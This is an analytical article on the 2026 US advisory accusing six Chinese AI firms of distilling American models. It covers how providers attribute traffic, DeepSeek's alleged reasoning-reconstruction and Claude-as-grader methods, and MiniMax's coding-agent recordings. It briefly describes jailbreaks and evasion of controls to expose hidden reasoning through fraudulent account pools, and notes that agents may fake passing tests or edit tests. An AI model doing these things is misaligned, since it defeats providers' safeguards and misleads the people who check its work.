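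Anthropic had publicly accused three of the firms in February 2026, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered a question about distillation in April. So the Chinese government knew about the accusations by then, though it may not have known whether they were true.

### The six firms

The table uses the agencies' own names for the American models. The row on Z.AI follows SecureWorld's account.

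| Firm | Alleged period | American models named | Abilities sought | Model said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-4 Mini; Grok 4; previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Legal work, rule-driven tasks, answering questions, coaching, agent functions, creative and workplace writing, supervised fine-tuning | R1 and V3 |
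| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking; GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (from Claude Fable 5) |
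| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters, combining training methods | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini | Coding and agent functions | Step 4 |
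| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | SecureWorld names none |

Some entries on the lists are imprecise, although the lists are unusually specific for a public document. OpenAI has no model called "GPT-4 Nano", so the agencies presumably mean GPT-4.1 nano. CyberScoop counts 18 models on Moonshot's list, but one appears twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its popular name, Nano Banana. The same list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that Moonshot could have downloaded and distilled without opening an account. MiniMax's list includes Claude Code, which is a coding tool that runs on Claude models rather than a model itself.

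Some of the "abilities" are training methods. When the agencies write that Moonshot distilled reinforcement learning, they may mean that it had American models write practice tasks, grade its own model's answers, or help with training software. These would affect the student model in very different ways, and the agencies do not say which they mean.

### Earlier accusations

The accusations go back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, made the same charge. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, by the American privacy group EPIC, acknowledged that Sacks might be right but urged readers to look for evidence before drawing conclusions.

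In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The average was nearly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so many of the accounts might have looked ordinary individually.

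On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Axios reports that he also described the use of proxy accounts and of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Anthropic had named the same three firms two months earlier, so the cable adds confirmation only if the department had its own evidence.

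Moonshot became the main target of distillation accusations over the summer. It released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that the model matched leading Western ones such as Claude Fable 5, which immediately prompted accusations of distillation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. CyberScoop reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training on Fable 5. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

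Moonshot has faced new accusations since the advisory. Reuters reported that the firm began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

### How a provider links requests to a firm

To find out which rival is distilling its model through false accounts, a provider first has to work out which accounts belong together, and then connect the group to a company.

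Accounts often have the same operator if they connect from the same network addresses, registered with similar details, or paid in the same way. If hundreds of accounts start and stop sending prompts at the same times, or all switch to a new model on the same day, one system is probably controlling them. The prompts may also be near copies of one another, like the tens of thousands of variations on a data analyst prompt that Anthropic described.

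Some evidence must then link the group to a named firm, such as a network address that belongs to the firm. Metadata, the information sent with each request other than the prompt, can also identify the user or the program. Anthropic says that metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, as Bouchard reports. Such a match is much stronger evidence than a network address in Beijing. Anthropic says it attributed all three of its February cases with high confidence, using network addresses, metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

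Several clues can be convincing together even if each is weak. Suppose that one unrelated account in 100 would match a group's payment details by chance, and one in 50 would match its working hours. If these are independent, only one unrelated account in 5,000 would match both. Proxy resellers undermine this reasoning because all of a reseller's customers may share its addresses, its payment methods and the timing of its software, so the clues are no longer independent. An investigator may then be nearly certain which reseller was used but have almost no evidence of which customer sent a given request.

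Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the people in China who use transfer stations, which can sell access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. If a provider attributed all of a transfer station's traffic to one AI firm, it would count many of these people's requests as distillation.

A provider could also undercount the exchanges used for distillation. According to Lawfare, resellers sell logs of their customers' requests and replies to Chinese model makers, so a firm could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a question. The provider would see only ordinary people writing code or essays. Some resellers also charge for a frontier model but pass the requests to a cheaper one, so a firm that bought those answers might believe it was distilling Claude when it was distilling another model.

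### Evidence and interests

The accusation against a firm is fully true only if the firm was behind the requests, kept the replies as training data, and used them to train the model that the agencies name. The American companies' records are good evidence about the requests but weaker evidence about their purpose, which the companies have to infer from the kind and number of prompts. The records normally contain nothing about the training, because the firm does that on its own computers. Yet the agencies also make claims about training, such as that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

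The agencies may have other sources, since intercepting foreign communications is part of the NSA's job. Some details seem to come from inside the firms. For instance, the agencies describe MiniMax using Claude Code for its own software development, and SecureWorld reports that they describe how StepFun organised access around pools of employee accounts. But a provider might have worked out some of this from its logs, and the agencies don't explain how they learned it. In their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they cite only DeepSeek's technical report, for the training cost.

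At least part of the evidence came from the AI industry. According to SecureWorld, the agencies point to industry disclosures about proxy networks that managed tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. Where the agencies rely on the same records as Anthropic, their agreement with the company adds little independent evidence. The separate accusations against DeepSeek by OpenAI and Anthropic are better corroboration, because each company can see only the traffic to its own models.

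Keeping the records private is understandable. They contain customers' data, and publishing the clues that exposed a campaign would help the next one avoid detection. An intelligence agency also protects its sources. But without the records, outsiders cannot recount the exchanges, check whether a provider grouped the accounts correctly, or find out how many innocent customers it included. They also cannot inspect the Chinese firms' training data, which would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

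The companies supplying the records compete with the firms they accuse. Associated Press (2026) reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have been gaining users in the United States, where some see them as cheaper and more efficient alternatives to American ones. The American companies benefit if customers or officials come to regard those models as copies. EPIC made a similar point about the first claims against DeepSeek, arguing that everyone involved had reasons to present DeepSeek's success as a violation of norms "whether or not it did happen". CyberScoop notes that the American companies are also defending themselves against artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on copyrighted work without permission.

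The US government isn't neutral either. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", MeriTalk reports. On the day the advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to the Associated Press.

None of this means the records are false. Anthropic's disclosure was also somewhat embarrassing, since the company admitted that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got into its service. Large-scale querying probably took place, and the providers probably traced at least some of it to the right firms. The exact totals and the claims about which answers went into which model are less certain.

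### The Chinese replies

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and without legal basis", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, but said it was willing to discuss AI on equal terms.

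The ministry also pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is a fair reply to objections to distillation itself, but the agencies object to how the Chinese firms allegedly got access. The ministry says China's open-source models are available to companies everywhere, so an American company does not need the alleged methods to distil them.

Other officials gave broader denials. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, the Associated Press reported. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun had called the April memorandum's claims "entirely baseless", The Peninsula reported.

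*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Foreign Ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies or dispute the account of how they routed their requests. The Commerce Ministry had been more direct in July, after the accusations over Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, summarises that statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* as a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models, together with an argument that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, but the ministry would hardly need the argument if its denial were convincing.

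The Next Web reports that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions or lawsuits has good reason to say nothing even if it is innocent. But it leaves the public without the firms' own accounts of where their training data came from.

### Comparing release dates

Anyone can check whether the accusations fit the models' public release dates. For each pair of models that the agencies connect, the American model must have been available long enough before the Chinese firm released its own for the firm to collect answers, train on them and test the result.

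DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 (Recorded Future, 2025). The earliest Claude model that the agencies list for DeepSeek, Claude 3.7, came out that February, so it cannot have helped to train the original R1. It could have helped to train the revised R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025, after the alleged distillation period ended in "mid-2025", so either the period or the list must be wrong.

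Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That was enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune K3 on them, since fine-tuning on a small set can take less than an hour, as the *s1* experiment showed. The answers probably didn't play much part in K3's pretraining, because pretraining a model of this kind normally takes months. If the allegation is true, Moonshot most likely added the Fable 5 data near the end of training.

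If a pair of models fails the test, the agencies' claim about that pair is wrong as worded, unless the firm had early access to the American model or later updated its own. The firm may still have distilled other American models, or used this one's answers in a later release. Passing shows only that the firm had the opportunity, because every American model on sale before a Chinese release passes, including those the Chinese firm never used.

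## DeepSeek: written-out reasoning and model-graded answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek has run an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models. They name V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. They say the firm wanted to reduce its computing and research costs.

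In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude, but did not say how long they took. In September it reported over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026. That averages about 864,000 a day, which is more than all the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. At that rate, DeepSeek would have reached the February total in a little over four hours.

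The two counts may not measure the same activity. Anthropic alleges that by July DeepSeek was also passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude. It does not say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges came from customers, or how many DeepSeek kept for training. The July exchanges also came too late to help V3 or R1. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek had released V4 by the spring, so any benefit would have gone to later models.

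The evidence linking the February traffic to DeepSeek is fairly strong, if Anthropic describes it accurately. The accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the firm. Anthropic is also confident that DeepSeek was behind the July campaign, but it doesn't mention tracing that one to individuals. It says some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried DeepSeek's requests. Such overlap makes resellers' traffic hard to attribute.

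### Reasoning written after the answer

Anthropic says one notable DeepSeek technique was to give Claude a completed response and ask it to imagine the reasoning behind it, then write that reasoning out step by step. A developer can put this reasoning between the original question and answer to make an example for supervised fine-tuning. The student model then learns to produce the reasoning before the answer, as a reasoning model does.

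The answer can come from any source, such as a textbook, the developer's own model or an earlier exchange with Claude. The technique therefore turns many answers that lack reasoning into reasoning data, even if the teacher's provider hides the real reasoning traces.

But reasoning that Claude writes for a known answer may be quite different from the reasoning that would have found it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A model that doesn't know the answer might try dividing by 3, 7, 11 and 13, give up, and then notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97. A model that already has the answer can write "Let's try 83", do the division and confirm that it works. Every line is correct, but none of them shows how to find 83, which is the hard part. A student model trained on many such examples learns to state the right number and check it,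 but doesn't learn how to find the number in a new problem.

Probability notation makes the difference clearer. Write s for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. A reasoning model first draws r with probability q(r | s), then draws a with probability q(a | s, r). Among the attempts that end in a particular answer, a line of reasoning therefore appears with probability

q(r | s, a) = q(r | s) q(a | s, r) / q(a | s).

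DeepSeek built R1's fine-tuning data using rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many attempts and keeps the correct ones. The model writes each attempt without seeing the answer, so the text includes its search for the answer, including any dead ends. A model given the answer and asked to explain it could in principle produce the same distribution of text, but nothing makes it do so. It writes what it has learned to treat as a good explanation, and good explanations usually leave out the dead ends.

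Even perfect sampling from that distribution would only give reasoning that *could* have led to the answer. If two methods give the same answer for 83 × 97, no one can tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

Reconstructed reasoning can still be useful. The *s1* experiment greatly improved its student with traces that often ended in wrong answers, so traces do not need to be flawless. Reconstructed traces can teach a student to break a problem into steps and show its working. They are probably worse at teaching it to recover from a mistake, because a writer who already knows the answer has little reason to make one.

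SecureWorld reports that the agencies classify DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning as a jailbreak, because providers restrict access to that reasoning. This description fits an attempt to expose hidden reasoning better than a request for the model to reconstruct its reasoning, which any maths student might make. Anthropic makes the more serious allegation that, in July 2026, DeepSeek got around a technical control and recovered reasoning from Claude Opus that customers would normally see only as a summary. If so, DeepSeek obtained text much closer to the reasoning Claude had actually used, and most of the weaknesses of reconstruction would not apply.

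### Claude as a grader

Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria with points attached). In effect, Claude would have served as the reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

Suppose DeepSeek's model writes four answers to a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A rubric gives 4 points for stating the right legal rule, 3 for applying it to the tenant's situation, 2 for explaining what to do next and 1 for clarity. Claude grades each answer, and the developer turns the scores into training weights with the scheme DeepSeek used for R1. The four scores in this example have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.12.

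| Answer | Rule (4) | Situation (3) | Next steps (2) | Clarity (1) | Score | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.41 |

Training then makes the tokens in answer A more likely and those in answer D less likely. Answers B and C have no effect. B states the law correctly and C gets it wrong, but their totals are the same, so the student learns nothing from the difference. The student is given no reference answer and learns only which of its own answers Claude scored higher. If Claude tends to give long or confident answers higher scores, the student will tend to write answers like that.

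Grading every attempt this way takes many exchanges. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a Qwen model used 512 attempts per step. At one exchange per attempt, 150,000 exchanges would cover 293 steps, but that run had more than 10,000. The 12.1 million exchanges in July would cover over 23,000 steps if DeepSeek had used them all for grading.

A cheaper method is to have Claude grade a sample of answers, train a separate reward model to predict the grades, and use that model to score the rest. DeepSeek's own reward model for helpfulness needed at least 264,000 judgements, four for each training pair. The February total, a bit more than half that number, could have been enough to train a useful reward model, but DeepSeek allegedly used the exchanges for other purposes too, and Anthropic gives no breakdown.

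*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, explains that the main reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1 training used only rule-based rewards, such as checking the final answer. Models that score by preference came in at the last stage, for general helpfulness and harmlessness. That recipe leaves a fairly limited place for an outside grader such as Claude.

DeepSeek had also tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 a score of 87.0, compared with 88.7 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking a majority vote over six V3 judgements raised V3's score to 89.6. By this measure, DeepSeek had little to gain at the end of 2024 from using Claude as a judge instead of V3, though later versions of Claude may well have offered more.

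Some of the grading by American models could also be ordinary benchmarking. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes running Claude and GPT-4o through their APIs to compare scores, and using GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two public benchmarks. A provider sees the same kind of request whether the customer puts the grade in a results table or uses it to train a model. But benchmarks do not normally require a model to invent reasoning for finished answers, so they cannot easily explain everything Anthropic describes.

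### Politically safe answers

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, including questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using Claude's answers as examples of how to avoid a topic tactfully.

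NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. This is consistent with DeepSeek training its models to follow the party line, but it doesn't show where the training examples came from. DeepSeek could have written them itself or generated them with one of its own models. If Anthropic is right about the requests, they had more effect on what DeepSeek's models would say than on what they could do.

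### Which versions of V3 and R1 could have benefited

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train "their R1 and V3 models". Most of the 12 did not exist when the original V3 and R1 came out. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both, including V3-0324 and R1-0528. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) dates V3-0324 to March 2025, and R1-0528 is named after its release date, 28 May. V3.1 followed in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. The table matches each American model with the first of these releases that came after it.

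| American model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next V3 or R1 release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", if GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
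| "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

If "R1 and V3 models" includes all the later versions, every American model on the list came out before at least one DeepSeek model it could have helped train. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the dates of the campaign, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 fit only if "mid-2025" includes August. The agencies may have combined a list of models from one source with a date range from another.

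The agencies also say that the campaign supplied data for "R1, released in early 2025", which can only mean the original R1. No Claude, Gemini or Grok model on the list was available in time for that model, which leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini.

These models were poor teachers for the abilities that made R1 famous. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. Filtering out GPT-4o's wrong answers would not help much, because few correct solutions to hard problems would remain. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 nearly matched, would have been a far better teacher, but the agencies do not list it.

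GPT-4o could have helped in other ways. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 38.2 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 24.9 for V3. The agencies say DeepSeek extracted abilities including creative and workplace writing, question answering, coaching and legal work, and GPT-4o was a plausible teacher for all of these. If the allegation about the original R1 is true, the distilled data probably contributed more to the model's manner as an assistant than to its mathematical ability.

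Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Because of its timing, this evidence bears more directly on the original V3 and R1 than either of Anthropic's counts does. It doesn't show which of OpenAI's models these people queried or what DeepSeek did with the data.

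### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's report puts V3's training cost at $5.576 million, which is the number of GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
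| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, since it is a price for GPU hours. It is not an estimate of the cost of developing V3, let alone R1, although people often quote it that way. Just Security, for example, gives roughly $6 million as the reported training cost of R1. At the same price per GPU hour, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would add about $200,000.

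The agencies have a different complaint, that the figure omits the "true cost" of the distilled data, on which they put no number.

If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the amount was probably small. Anthropic charged a list price of $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4's output. Ten billion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would have cost $150,000 at that price, or less than 3% of $5.6 million. Resellers charge much less. More expensive models and long prompts would raise the bill, but only an enormous campaign would make it a large part of the total.

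The agencies' complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent to build the teachers. A developer that trains on GPT-4o's answers benefits from OpenAI's spending without repeating it. This is a reasonable objection to citing $5.6 million as the price of building a strong model from nothing. It is a weaker objection to DeepSeek's arithmetic, because a company's training costs do not normally include what other people spent to produce its data, such as the cost of writing the books and web pages used in pretraining.

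Distillation also cannot explain why the counted costs were so low. Pretraining accounts for more than 95% of them, and ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 was trained on. DeepSeek attributes the low cost to engineering. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low numerical precision, which is faster and takes less memory. Without any distillation, V3's pretraining would have cost about the same, though the finished model might have been worse.

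DeepSeek's account supports part of the criticism. The V3 report says that V3 learned much of its reasoning by distillation, but from an early model in DeepSeek's own R1 series. To measure the effect, DeepSeek added such data to the training of an older model, V2.5, whose scores rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench. V3's later training took only 5,000 GPU hours in total, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed, so the $5.6 million figure almost certainly leaves out the cost of training the R1-series teacher. That is an important cost of the distilled data, even if DeepSeek never copied an American model.

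### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek gave its most direct answer about R1 in September 2025, before either of Anthropic's reports, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies. In its replies, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's pretraining data came from the web and would have included AI-generated text already online. The paper adds that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not add such material deliberately.

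V3 may therefore have learned something from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek sending them a question. This would make it difficult to prove distillation from a model's behaviour alone, because a phrase or habit typical of ChatGPT could come from a covert campaign or from an ordinary web page.

R1-Zero is the best support for DeepSeek's denial. DeepSeek trained it from V3's pretrained version with no supervised fine-tuning, and it came within about two points of the finished R1 on the AIME. If DeepSeek describes the training accurately, very little of R1's mathematical ability came from examples copied after pretraining. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it was good enough without them.

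The full R1 had more opportunities than R1-Zero to learn from another company's model. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples with a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A later round of fine-tuning included writing and other general tasks. Answers from GPT-4o could have been used in either round without improving R1's mathematics much.

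DeepSeek's denial is also limited to one model and the copying of OpenAI's reasoning. It does not cover grading by Claude, later versions of V3 or the exchanges that Anthropic counted in July 2026. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's general defence of distillation, reported by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, does not settle whether DeepSeek used Claude. DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 and Anthropic's account of what DeepSeek did later could both be true.

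## MiniMax: recordings of a coding agent at work

MiniMax allegedly wanted recordings of Claude working as a programmer, while DeepSeek allegedly wanted Claude's reasoning and grades. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about four fifths of its February total, and says they targeted agentic coding and tool use and coordination. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that MiniMax is based in Shanghai and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

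Anthropic says it compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product roadmap to confirm that the firm was behind them. It also says it found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic does not name that model, but the NSA, CISA and FBI name M2, which was built for coding and other agent work.

During the campaign, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours nearly half of MiniMax's traffic had moved to it. According to SecureWorld, the agencies take this as evidence that MiniMax was monitoring American providers and had its infrastructure ready. The switch is better evidence of a single operator than of distillation, because any programming team might want the newest model, and it is easy to change the model named in a request. If some of the accounts belonged to resellers, their ordinary customers may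 have switched too.

The February count is still the main public figure for MiniMax. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures for five of the seven Chinese labs covered in Anthropic's September report, but not for MiniMax.

### How a recording becomes training data

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to open a file. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads everything so far before it writes again. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report, the full trajectory is

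τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

where r is reasoning, a is an action and o is an observation, meaning whatever the computer returns.

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but a customer who spends exactly $50 is charged for shipping. The table shows how a teacher model might fix the bug. The token counts are invented.

| Part of the recording | Written by | Tokens | Use in training |
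|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a list of tools | Developer | 2,000 | Context |
| The bug report | User | 60 | Context |
| "The rule is probably in the shipping code", and a search command | Teacher | 40 | Target |
| Search result: shipping.py | Computer | 150 | Context |
| Command to open shipping.py | Teacher | 20 | Target |
| The file, with the condition "total > 50" | Computer | 900 | Context |
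| "Exactly 50 fails this condition", a change to "total >= 50", and a command to run the tests | Teacher | 110 | Target |
| Result: 41 tests pass, and one for the checkout page fails | Computer | 300 | Context |
| "The checkout page must have its own copy of the rule", and a command to open checkout.py | Teacher | 50 | Target |
| The file, with the same condition | Computer | 700 | Context |
| The same change, and a command to run the tests | Teacher | 80 | Target |
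| Result: all 42 tests pass | Computer | 100 | Context |
| A short summary for the user | Teacher | 60 | Target |

The student trains on this recording with the same kind of loss as for any other saved answer, but only the teacher's tokens count. If x stands for the instructions and the bug report, then

loss = − Σ log p(r_t, a_t | x, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_(t−1)), summed over every step t.

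The observations appear only to the right of the bar, as context. The student reads all 4,570 tokens but learns to produce only 360 of them, about 8%. Training it to produce the rest would be counterproductive. A real computer will supply the test results when the student is in use, and a student that had learned to write them itself might make up a passing result.

The teacher wrote six replies, so a provider would count six exchanges. Real tasks often take many more. At 50 replies per task, 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 recordings. A developer can also split a recording into separate steps, each pairing the situation so far with the teacher's next action. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) does this with published recordings of agents using tools and websites.

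### Keeping the recordings that work

The developer still has to find out whether the agent fixed the bug. MiniMax's report describes checking bug fixes with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken code and should pass after the repair. This example has two, one for the shipping rule and one for the checkout page. The other 40 are pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must keep passing.

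An agent that stopped after its first edit would fail the checkout test, so the developer would discard its recording. An agent that made shipping free for everyone would pass both fail-to-pass tests but fail a pass-to-pass test that checks that a $30 order is charged for shipping. The developer should run its own copy of the tests at the end, in case the agent has edited them.

Recordings can be rejected for reasons other than failing tests. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an openly documented model for mathematics and web research. Its developers removed research trajectories that had invalid tool instructions, or actions and results that did not match. They also found that fine-tuning on agent recordings alone made the model worse at interacting with tools. Mixing in general examples throughout training worked better than teaching general skills first and agent skills afterwards.

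### Why the recordings are valuable

Each coding task needs a realistic problem, a working copy of the software and tests that show whether a repair works. MiniMax collected proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and kept the accepted ones that came with relevant tests. For each change, an AI agent had to build an environment in which the old software would run. This was harder for languages other than Python because they often need particular combinations of compilers and supporting software. MiniMax then checked that the original programmers' repair passed the tests, and used a model to add missing details to the problem description.

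Developers can reuse a finished task. If a better teacher model comes out, they can give it the same bugs and tests and record its solutions, which would be a good reason to switch models within a day.

Good recordings are hard to get, even for developers who have tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, notes that suitable recordings are scarce and cover a limited range of tasks. Some developers make substitutes by taking written reasoning and replacing some of its steps with tool calls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared these substitutes with recordings of a model actually using tools, and reports that student models trained on the real recordings did clearly better on competition mathematics.

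The shipping example suggests why. After its first repair proved incomplete, the teacher read the failed test, found that the rule existed in two places, and fixed the second copy. These steps are the useful part of the recording, and a recording of only the final code would omit them.

Hidden reasoning would make the recording less useful to the student, because it would show the teacher opening checkout.py after the failed test but not why. MiniMax's own tests suggest that such explanations also help an agent while it works. The company's models did consistently better with access to their earlier reasoning, especially on software engineering and long web searches.

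### Mistakes the teacher never makes

A student that copies these recordings learns to recover from the teacher's mistakes rather than its own. The student might edit the wrong file, write a command in a format the computer rejects, or run the same failing test repeatedly, and a strong teacher's recordings contain few examples of how to recover from these mistakes.

Reinforcement learning fills this gap, with the tests scoring the student's own attempts. It's harder than with a mathematics problem, since one result at the end has to guide training on everything the agent did. MiniMax says its trajectories can run to 192,000 tokens and contain thousands of actions. It therefore adds smaller rewards along the way:

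reward at step t = α × process + β × speed + performance.

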